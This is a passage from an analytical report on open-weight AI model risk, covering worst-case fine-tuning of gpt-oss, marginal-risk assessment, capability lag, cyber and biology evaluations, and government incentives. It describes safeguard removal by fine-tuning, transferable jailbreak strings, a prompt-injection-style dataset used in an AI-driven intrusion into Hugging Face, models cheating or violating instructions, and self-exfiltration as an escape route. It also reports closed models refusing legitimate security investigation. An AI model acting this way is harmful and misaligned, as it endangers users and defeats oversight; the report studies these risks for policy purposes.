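The field had made little further progress by August 2026. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list 16 unsolved problems in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, from training data to tracking models after release, and describe research on safety tools for open weights as limited. They argue that progress will require developers to be open about their methods and tests as well as their weights. Özcan and colleagues think it is too early to give up on technical safeguards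 and want the companies that publish weights to invest more in them. For now, a developer should assume that a determined user can get past any safeguard in a published model.

### Testing for the worst case before release

A developer that makes this assumption can still ask how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. Earlier open-weight releases usually came with figures on how often the model refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI saw a basic flaw in this, because the figures describe the model as released, not what an attacker could turn it into. Before the release of gpt-oss, they therefore tried to make the larger of the two gpt-oss models as dangerous as they could.

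OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and perhaps several million dollars' worth of computing time, who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and it did as well as before on general tests. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on computer security exercises in which the model has to break into a system to find hidden text. They did not test whether the model could help to improve AI systems, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they judged it to be far from dangerous in that area.

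The threshold was "High" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding which abilities need stronger protection. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The main comparison was with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had placed below High in both fields. For biology, Wallace and colleagues also tested open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, to see how much gpt-oss would add to what anyone could already download.

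| Test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on creating biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
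| Four outside biology tests by SecureBio | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level security exercises | Lower | Not compared |
| Simulated attacks on a network | Neither succeeded without hints | Not compared |

Retraining helped much more in biology than in computer security. Much of the gain in biology came from ending the refusals and adding the browser. The original model had never refused the security exercises, and browsing rarely helped with them. It failed them mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve three-quarters of them.

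According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model might slightly increase the biological abilities of open-weight models but would not advance them much, and OpenAI released it.

The comparison with other open models probably overstates how much gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the others in the same way. The comparison with the High threshold may understate what gpt-oss could do, because the researchers had fairly little training material and used simple software around the model. They acknowledge that a more elaborate set-up, or adding back the biology text that OpenAI had removed, might have made it more capable.

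A test before release also cannot show what people will do with the same weights later. Software that splits a task among several copies of a model keeps improving, fine-tuning gets cheaper, and somebody may assemble better training material or combine the model with a newer one. If a later test gives a worse result, the developer can tighten access to a closed model but can do little about one it has released openly. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend stricter thresholds for open-weight models, to leave a margin for what the developer can't control later.

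Comparing each release only with existing models can miss a series of small increases in risk that add up to a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. They expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High if progress continued at a similar pace, and they called for investment in society's defences against biological threats and cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists defences that do not depend on which model an attacker has used, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. It adds that there is little evidence so far on how well such measures work against AI-related risks.

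OpenAI chose the threshold, ran most of the tests and made the decision, with no outside oversight. It still published more about its testing than its competitors did. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

### Whether closed models are any easier to control

Closed models are also unsafe. Thieves can steal their weights, and customers misuse them. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (November 2025) found that skilled attackers, given ten attempts, could get past a model's safeguards about half the time. A model might also escape its developer's control, for instance by copying its own weights to another computer, though Seger and colleagues called this more speculative. Tse and colleagues do not list loss of control among the risks that open release makes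 worse, because they see no substantial evidence that it does. It may therefore seem unfair to hold these dangers against open models.

The provider of a closed model can still act after a failure. It has a record of each attempt to get round the model's safeguards and may close an account after a few, whereas an attacker with a private copy of a released model can try thousands of times without anyone noticing. A provider that sells fine-tuning can inspect customers' training data. It can also block a newly discovered way round its safeguards for every customer at once, and shut the service down if a model proves too dangerous.

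This reply depends on the provider noticing the problem and choosing to act. It also doesn't apply to stolen weights, because the provider can't control a thief's copy any more than a published one, although fewer people will have it unless the thief passes it on. Open models can also make closed ones harder to protect. Seger and colleagues describe how researchers used the weights of two open models to generate strings of characters that got past those models' safeguards, and found that the same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

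A closed model isn't necessarily safe, but its provider can usually limit the damage. The provider's control can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong, as it did when the export-control order cut off Anthropic's customers.

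## How much danger a release adds

The marginal risk of a release is the danger it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, other open models and existing tools. This risk can be small even if nobody can recall or monitor the model. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds no danger. The added danger may be large if a model writes a working attack on a web browser for somebody who could not otherwise have written or bought one.

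*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a procedure, and the US government took up the idea in its report on open weights later that year. Some of the paper's 25 authors worked at Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish or host open models.

### The six steps

The procedure comes from threat modelling, the way computer security specialists work out what they need to protect and from whom.

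1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six of them incomplete. Those six could still be right, but none showed on its own that open models had increased the danger. One had found that an open model could give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but the same information was already on the internet.

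When Mozilla fixes a security fault in its Firefox browser, it publishes the corrected code before the updated browser reaches users. The interval between the two is called the patch gap. In an experiment reported in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. The model identified the faults from Mozilla's fixes and built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Anyone who merely opened the attacker's web page could lose saved passwords and any file on the computer.

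The threat is a criminal with a few thousand dollars who wants passwords from Firefox users. Part of this risk is old, because skilled attackers could always study published fixes and have long had automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program random input until something breaks. Software companies have also long defended themselves by paying outsiders who report faults and by building systems in layers so that one fault rarely exposes everything.

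In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues worked through a similar example and judged the marginal risk to be low, because they knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search for software faults with an open model. The Firefox experiment supplies evidence of the ability, but the marginal risk also depends on what the same criminal could get from a closed model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. If that is typical, an unskilled criminal can't easily replace GLM-5.3 with a closed model, so most of its ability adds to the risk, though a skilled criminal has more options. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai.

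New defences look feasible. Mozilla could shorten the patch gap or delay publishing the most revealing fixes, which it could identify by running GLM-5.3 itself. Users who put off updates would still be exposed.

The last step is to list the assumptions behind this analysis. Ament and colleagues are researchers, and a criminal might use the model less well. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The third assumption looks much less likely to hold than it did in 2024. On this evidence, the marginal risk is no longer low, at least for the days or weeks after each fix.

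### Where the measure can mislead

If a rule lets developers publish any model that adds less than some amount *t* to the existing danger, *n* releases can increase the danger by almost *n* × *t* without anyone breaking the rule.

The general ability of open-weight models has risen in a similar way. The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many test results into one score. Five open-weight models released between July 2025 and April 2026 scored 145.8, 146.5, 148.2, 149.9 and 151.6. No step was larger than 1.8 points, which is well within the uncertainty of a single score. The total rise was 5.8 points, slightly more than the difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The index doesn't measure danger, but a regulator who looked at each release separately would have had little reason to object.

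Each release also becomes part of the baseline for judging the next, as earlier Chinese models did when OpenAI assessed gpt-oss. A cautious developer's release therefore looks safer if a careless competitor has already published a similar model.

Another objection is that a lack of past harm is weak evidence about the next generation of models. If nobody has caused a disaster with one year's open models, those models may just not have been good enough. Attackers also seldom reveal which model they used. The 2024 finding of low marginal risk rested partly on the absence of known cases, and two and a half years later it needs revising.

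Kapoor and colleagues anticipated some of this. They wrote that the risk would change as models and defences developed, and they did not offer the framework as a complete rule for deciding on releases. The framework does not weigh benefits against risks, ignores what society loses when a developer holds a model back, and covers only threats that someone has already identified. A government can fix the accumulation problem by measuring against a fixed date or by also capping total danger.

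A stronger defence of the rising baseline is that it is accurate. If an equally capable model is already on thousands of computers, withholding another one protects nobody. This argument is convincing for a single developer but less so for a government that could influence several developers at once, because a government can affect the baseline as well as the danger each release adds.

Nobody can prove that a future model will be harmless, so a rule that demanded such proof would stop every release. Tests of what a model can do are a reasonable substitute, since they don't depend on anyone having been harmed. The Firefox experiment and OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss were both tests of this kind. They only help if somebody runs them before the weights are public.

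### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Closed models usually reach a given level of ability before open-weight models do. This delay, called the capability lag, determines how long a dangerous ability stays behind a provider's safeguards. Several organisations have tried to measure it.

Epoch AI uses its general index. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own security tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used 291 hacking tasks and included ten professional security experts in its testing, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Epoch AI later made a separate security index, which *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry,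 2026) applied to GLM-5.3.

| Estimate | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder, 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

An earlier AISI report, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, drew on outside data and put the general lag at four to eight months.

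Epoch AI's four-month figure is an average for the best open-weight models since January 2026. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2, three days after K2.6. The average difference in score was 8 points.

This estimate is rough. The plausible range for K2.6's score is 148 to 159, or from slightly behind GPT-5 to slightly ahead of GPT-5.5. Developers can also train a model to do well on public tests, which makes the lag look shorter. The count starts when a closed model is released, although its developer may have been using it internally for months.

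AISI measured hacking ability in two ways. It first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems that usually require a specialist with ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February 2026, a lag of four months. AISI then used The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, a lag of seven months.

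AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks also had no defenders. But AISI did not tune its software to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The results don't cover biology or persuasion.

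The longer lag Lee and Barry found doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened again, since they used a different measure and a later model. The best closed models also improved a great deal between April and October. AISI described Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, as some of the largest advances in hacking ability it had seen, and warned that it could not predict from its July estimate whether open models would match them as quickly.

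### What defenders can do with the time

AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. While only closed models have a new ability, their providers can give it to people who protect important systems before attackers get it without safeguards.

Mythos Preview is the clearest example so far. Anthropic described it in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. The company gave access only to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Their head start lasted about four months, until Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, which Fasano and colleagues also consider strong at building complete attacks.

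GLM-5.3 may not have matched Mythos Preview overall. If Lee and Barry's lag of six or seven months is counted back from its release, its overall hacking score matches those of closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. An open model can apparently gain one dangerous ability before it catches up on average, so a government that plans around the average lag may have less time than it expects.

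After a fault is found, somebody still has to write a fix, publish it and get it onto people's computers. The Firefox experiment indicates that the published fix can itself help an attacker. Finding thousands of faults therefore creates thousands of patch gaps. The head start most helped organisations that Anthropic had chosen and that could install updates quickly.

### What the assessment of Kimi K3 found

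AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with the open-weight model that was previously best at hacking and with the best closed US models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US closed models |
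|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full control of the target, out of 41 cases | Not stated | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

ExploitBench consists of 41 real faults in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model scores for each stage of turning a fault into an attack, and the last stage lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The Decoder, which reported the 76% average, suggested that K3 may have fallen short because of distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another.

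K3 completed the whole attack on the simulated network in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't prevent the attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if somebody directs it to and gives it a way in.

This is the closest available evidence to a measurement of what one release adds. An attacker who had GLM-5.2 in June gained perhaps six more steps from K3 in July. The comparison with closed models is harder to interpret, because the testers switched off those models' outer safeguards to see the most they could do. It shows how much more able the closed models were, but not how much of that ability an ordinary criminal could have used, which is what marginal risk depends on. The assessment was also preliminary, and K3's overall hacking score was based on ExploitBench alone. In addition, a real company would have alarms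 and staff to respond to them.

### Attackers who used DeepSeek

Reports of real attacks cover what tests leave out, but they usually show less clearly what part open weights played. On 29 October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described a campaign by Vapor Panda, its name for a hacking group linked to China. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* quotes CrowdStrike's finding that the group had targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American defence and semiconductor firms.

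The group used ARTEX, a program that gives a language model hacking tools and divides an intrusion into tasks for several copies of the model. A person directed the work by typing instructions in Chinese. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike counted about 140 of the targets as compromised, some with only moderate confidence. The company confirmed further activity inside nine. A CrowdStrike executive said that a person at a keyboard issues up to 40 commands an hour, and that the rate could pass 1,500 with ARTEX.

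So the attackers clearly gained speed from AI, but it is uncertain whether open weights contributed. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that they ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. ARTEX can apparently also connect to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek both publishes weights and sells access to a hosted service, and none of these accounts establishes which the group used. If they used the hosted service, DeepSeek could have blocked them, and the published weights added no danger.

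DeepSeek's low price was probably part of the attraction. In AISI's tests, a simulated attack that used 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. CrowdStrike counted roughly 1.4 billion input tokens in a single Vapor Panda intrusion. At the same rates, that many tokens would cost about $17 with V4-Pro and $1,200 with Opus 4.6, though the actual cost depends on which version of DeepSeek the attackers used and how they ran it.

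TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research firm, similarly found that Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is cheap, fairly capable and easy to adapt, and has weak safeguards (NDTV, *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*). TeamT5 also reported that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work. It had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, which it thinks is too expensive for hackers to run, so the most capable open-weight model may not be the one that adds the most danger. Hackers had also used ChatGPT and Claude Code, so keeping a model closed doesn't stop them from using it.

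### The biology trial

The best evidence on biological weapons comes from an experiment that included no open-weight models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Participants were trained only in safety and, before the random assignment, in how to use language models.

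The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is no meaningful difference. On cell culture alone, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but met it among people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

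The participants' impressions support this result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and the people with AI found it less useful at the end than in the second week. The models were good at giving step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often produced wrong DNA sequences. Models that outperform experts in written tests may therefore not help a beginner much in the lab, so a developer who assesses a release with written tests alone may overestimate the danger it adds.

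The trial can't rule out a substantial effect, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results don't cover trained biologists or software built specially for laboratory work. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so the absolute success rates are a poor guide to a real attempt.

However, its design suits the question of marginal risk unusually well because the control group had internet access. It also bears indirectly on open weights. The developers' safety filters were switched off, as they would be for somebody running a downloaded model, and open models have since caught up with those in the trial. Kimi K2.6 scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's general index than GPT-5, which participants could use for roughly the last two weeks. If general ability is a fair guide to ability in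 biology, a beginner with an open-weight model from spring 2026 might therefore have gained about as little, though later models could help more.

### When defenders needed an open model

In July 2026 an automated system broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It got in through a dataset that contained hidden commands, then collected passwords and spread to several groups of the company's computers over a weekend. Investigators then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions.

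The company's security team first sent these records to leading closed models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, running it on Hugging Face's own machines, and reconstructed the intrusion in hours instead of the usual days. This analysis did not send the attacker's data or the stolen passwords outside the company.

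Hugging Face did not know at the time whether the intruder was a closed model or an open one. OpenAI (2026) disclosed five days later that its own closed models had carried out the attack during an evaluation. Other closed models had refused to help with the investigation, and an open model had done that work. Open weights therefore helped the defender in this case, which reverses the usual picture of who benefits from them.

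This is one case, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models. The company wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised others to choose a capable model and have it ready on their own hardware before an attack.

A closed provider could solve part of the problem by approving security teams in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them, much as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. That would not help a small company that had no approval when it was attacked. It would also require victims to send sensitive records to an outside firm during an emergency. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) notes that Hugging Face had tried other models before it relied on a Chinese one, so a comparable American open model might have worked as well.

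### Which threats openness helps against

Whether open weights favour defenders depends on what the defenders have to do, and how fast.

Attackers and defenders need much the same ability to find software faults. Kapoor and colleagues thought that defenders had an advantage because they have better access to their own systems and can search them constantly. Attackers, however, need only one fault that the defenders missed. Open weights let both small security teams and criminals work privately and cheaply. A company that can install a correction within a day probably gains more than its attackers do, but a hospital with old equipment that it can't update probably doesn't, because it can't repair the faults it finds.

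Defenders also need a model that follows instructions more than attackers do. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 succeeded at multi-stage attacks but, in separate evaluations, violated its instructions. An investigator working on a damaged system has to care how the model carries out a task, even if a criminal using it to get into a network may not.

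Fraudulent email is a more favourable case because filters in email services and operating systems already catch many such messages, whether a person or a machine wrote them. Open models can make convincing messages easier to write, but they can also help build better filters.

Wide access helps defenders less against biological weapons than against hacking. The people who develop vaccines or screen orders for synthetic DNA are fairly few and easy to identify, so a closed provider could give them special access. Their work also takes much longer than installing a software update. The laboratory trial suggests that AI has given beginners only modest help so far, but a single successful attack could kill a great many people. The case for caution is therefore stronger for biological weapons than for hacking, even though the evidence of actual misuse is weaker.

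Under the framework, sexual images of real people made without their consent are the clearest case against openness. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk in 2024. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and an automated service on Telegram had produced over 100,000 before open image models were common. Open models made it possible to fine-tune a model on a particular person and share it with people who have no technical skill. Access to the same model does not help the victims. Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop, so restricting them now would achieve little. Kapoor and colleagues instead recommend action against models tailored to make such images and against the sites that distribute them.

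## What governments want from open models

Governments treat open-weight models differently, even though they have much the same evidence about them. One common explanation is political tradition. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* starts from the legal scholar Anu Bradford's division of AI regulation into a market-driven American regime, a rights-oriented European one and a state-led Chinese one. It also reports Wenlong Li's objection that these labels leave out conflicts inside each country and the gap between written rules and their enforcement.

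Labels such as "state-led" are also a poor guide to open models. Chinese companies have published most of the strongest open-weight models, although one might expect a state-led regime to keep its best technology to itself. A country's position in the market probably explains more. Free models threaten the income of companies that sell the best closed models, and a country without such companies has no such income to lose.

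### Eight aims

Governments may support or oppose open models for at least eight reasons, and most governments have several at once.

- Catching up with a leader. If foreign companies live by selling access to their models, a free model of nearly the same quality forces their prices down and leaves them less money for the next one. Webster suggests that Chinese leaders may welcome this effect as an answer to American controls on chips.
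- Foreign influence. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026) describes two ways in which a country can gain influence by exporting open models. In vertical lock-in, a country that adopts a model also adopts the chips, cloud services and standards that come with it. In horizontal lock-in, its companies build so many products on one family of models that changing to another becomes expensive.
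- Sovereign AI. A state may want AI that it can run and change without depending on a foreign company or government. Chatham House finds that national strategies for sovereign AI often give economic growth as a reason too.
- Competition at home. Open models can give customers a cheaper choice and limit the power of a few large companies. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence from one marketplace that the use of open and closed models shifts with their relative price and ability, which suggests that they do compete.
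- Public accountability. Citizens, researchers and courts may need to check a system that affects people's lives. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) argues that this takes public computing power and public institutions as well as open models, because few organisations can afford to run, adapt and oversee a model.
- Protection from misuse. A government may want to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals and hostile states.
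- Control of political information. Anyone can retrain a downloaded model to discuss forbidden subjects. Webster doubts that this will lead Beijing to stop releases, since the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware and anyone trying to reach a large Chinese audience still has to use platforms that verify identities.
- Protection of a technical lead. A government may want to stop foreign rivals from using or learning from its companies' best work.

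These aims call for different things to be public, as the table shows.

| Aim | Publish the weights? | Publish the training data? | Publish the test results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching up with a leader | Yes | No | Only good ones |
| Foreign influence | Yes | No | Only good ones |
| Sovereign AI | Yes | Helpful | Helpful |
| Competition at home | Yes | Helpful to companies that train models | Helpful to customers |
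| Public accountability | Helpful | Yes, or a full description | Yes |
| Protection from misuse | Not for dangerous models | Not if the data is dangerous | Yes, except details that help attackers |
| Control of political information | Only with approved answers trained in | No | Not on political subjects |
| Protection of a technical lead | No | No | Mostly harmless |

Officials can sincerely support open models without caring much about transparency. A government that wants to catch up in AI or gain influence can get what it wants from a model's weights alone. Publishing the training data would help rivals and might reveal copyrighted text, censored sources or answers copied from a competitor's model. Publishing poor safety test results would put off foreign users. Sovereign AI and competition at home also depend mainly on the weights, though data and test results would help. Only public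 accountability requires the data and test results, and a government can pursue part of that goal by making closed developers disclose more.

### What a country's position predicts

A country whose best model is a year behind the leading one loses little by publishing the weights, because foreign rivals would learn almost nothing from them and few foreign customers would have paid for the model. The marginal risk is probably low too. Publishing also gains the country users abroad and puts pressure on the leader's prices.

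These drawbacks grow as the country catches up. Rivals can learn more from its weights, customers become willing to pay, and the marginal risk of a release increases. A country that is behind should therefore favour release at first and grow cautious near the frontier, starting with its strongest models. The theory doesn't predict exactly when this shift will happen, because better models also attract more users and so bring more influence.

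Özcan and colleagues similarly predicted in 2025 that China might adopt a "tier-based" policy, encouraging open weights up to some level of ability and protecting the most advanced models as national assets. By July 2026, Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to top models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The draft export controls that followed in October resemble a tier-based policy. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists thresholds of 10^26 FLOP of training compute, two trillion parameters and a place among the world's top ten models. The draft was not yet law, and it is evidence from only one country.

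A country whose companies lead with closed models is likely to be divided over open ones. The leading companies lose customers to free alternatives, while companies that sell chips, rent out computers or build products on other people's models benefit from them. Officials may disagree too. A security agency may want to protect the country's lead, while a trade ministry may want foreigners to build on the country's models, which is easier if the models are free.

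This division is clear in the United States. Microsoft (2026) and other companies opposed restrictions on open-weight models in their July letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Nvidia published. They argued that American leadership would depend on an open ecosystem that spreads AI into every sector, but acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". OpenAI and Anthropic, meanwhile, warned policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models. Policy in a country divided in this way is likely to shift with foreign competition. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond DeepSeek* that the American debate centred on the risks of open models until DeepSeek released R1, after which officials became more willing to accept those risks in order to compete. They add that some of this change had begun earlier.

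A state without frontier companies should want open models from anyone. It has no technical lead to protect, and each additional supplier makes it less dependent on the others. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* provides some evidence from an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 50 language-model projects in the index, 23 disclose that they build at least partly on an existing open-weight model. They use Meta's Llama 14 times, the French company Mistral's models seven times, Google's Gemma six times and Alibaba's Qwen five times. The United Arab Emirates built a flagship model on Qwen a few months after announcing a large AI project with American companies, so its close partnership with American suppliers did not prevent it from using a Chinese model.

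In the same index, 43 of the 50 projects have published their own weights or promised to. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, since a developer that starts from an open model usually releases its own under the same licence. The index also covers only governments that chose to support a model, which may be the ones most in favour of openness.

Open weights give even these states only part of what they want. The Centre for Future Generations warns that if Europe adopts Chinese open models uncritically, it will exchange one dependency for another. A state can keep using a model it has downloaded but may never get the next version. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the October draft as a sign that Beijing could stop the supply, though it has not done so.

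### A two-country example

So far, each country has acted alone. But misuse crosses borders, so a country that publishes a model gets most of the benefit and only part of the harm.

In a simple example, two countries each have a model they could release. A release is worth 3 to the country that makes it and causes harm of 4, which the two countries share equally. If only one country releases, it ends up with 3 − 2 = 1 and the other with −2. If both release, the outcome depends on whether the second release adds to the harm.

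| | If harms add up | If the second release adds no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither releases | 0 each | 0 each |
| One releases | 1 for that country, −2 for the other | 1 for that country, −2 for the other |
| Both release | −1 each | 1 each |

If the harms from each release add up, each country gains 1 by releasing its model, whatever the other does. It goes from 0 to 1 if the other withholds its model, and from −2 to −1 if the other releases. But if both release, each ends up at −1, worse than if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which neither country can solve alone. Both would gain from an agreement to withhold their models, but each would be tempted to break it.

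If the second release adds no harm, each country still has a reason to release, but the result is better for both because they get the benefit of two releases and the harm of only one. An agreement to withhold would now leave each country worse off by 1. Once one country has released its model, the other would give up 3 by holding back, without protecting anyone.

Governments would choose to release in both cases, so we can't infer from their releases which case is real. That depends on how much danger the second model adds. With these numbers, both countries are better off as long as the second release adds less than half the harm of the first. If both models help the same criminals break into the same computers, the second may add almost no harm. The harms are more likely to add up if one model is good at hacking and the other at biology.

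Whether a country gains from an open release also depends on how much of the harm it suffers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes a private developer as maximising π − χJ, where π is its profit, J is the total harm, discounted over time, and χ is the share of that harm it bears. The same formula works for a country. If the benefit is 3 and the total harm is 4, a country gains by releasing alone when it suffers less than three-quarters of the harm. A country that expects to be the main target should therefore be more careful than its market position suggests. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could eventually turn Beijing against open releases for this reason.

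Commey also applies the idea of marginal risk to each group separately, by asking how soon the group would have found a substitute without the release. The share of the ability that a release adds after t years is e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which a group finds substitutes. As a baseline, Commey assumes, without measurements, rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, about 61% of these attackers and 50% of these defenders would have found a substitute, so a release adds more for the defenders. Amateur criminals have few other ways to get the ability, so a release would add nearly all of it for them. In Commey's simulations, every policy from controlled access to almost unrestricted release came out best under some assumptions, so the model is more useful for deciding what to measure than for choosing a policy.

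The two-country example also treats the benefit of release as fixed, which is doubtful for some aims, such as influence. When both countries give models away, they compete for the same foreign users, so each gains less influence than it would by releasing alone. If the benefit falls from 3 to 2 when both release, each country ends up with a net −2 if the harms add up, or 0 if the second release adds no harm.

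### Companies make most of the decisions

Companies, not governments, publish most models. Meinhardt and colleagues find that DeepSeek succeeded with little or no direct help from the Chinese state, and that senior leaders took notice only after its V3 model had attracted wide attention. Government support for open models in China has mostly meant favourable conditions, such as trained engineers and computing infrastructure, and only some local governments pay for open-source work specifically.

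Companies have their own reasons for releasing open models. Alibaba hopes that people who use Qwen will buy its cloud services, and researchers want credibility among their peers. Baidu, whose chief executive had championed closed models, published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025 after open competitors succeeded. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) describes earlier economic research in which companies open their software to cut costs or enter markets where customers care about price.

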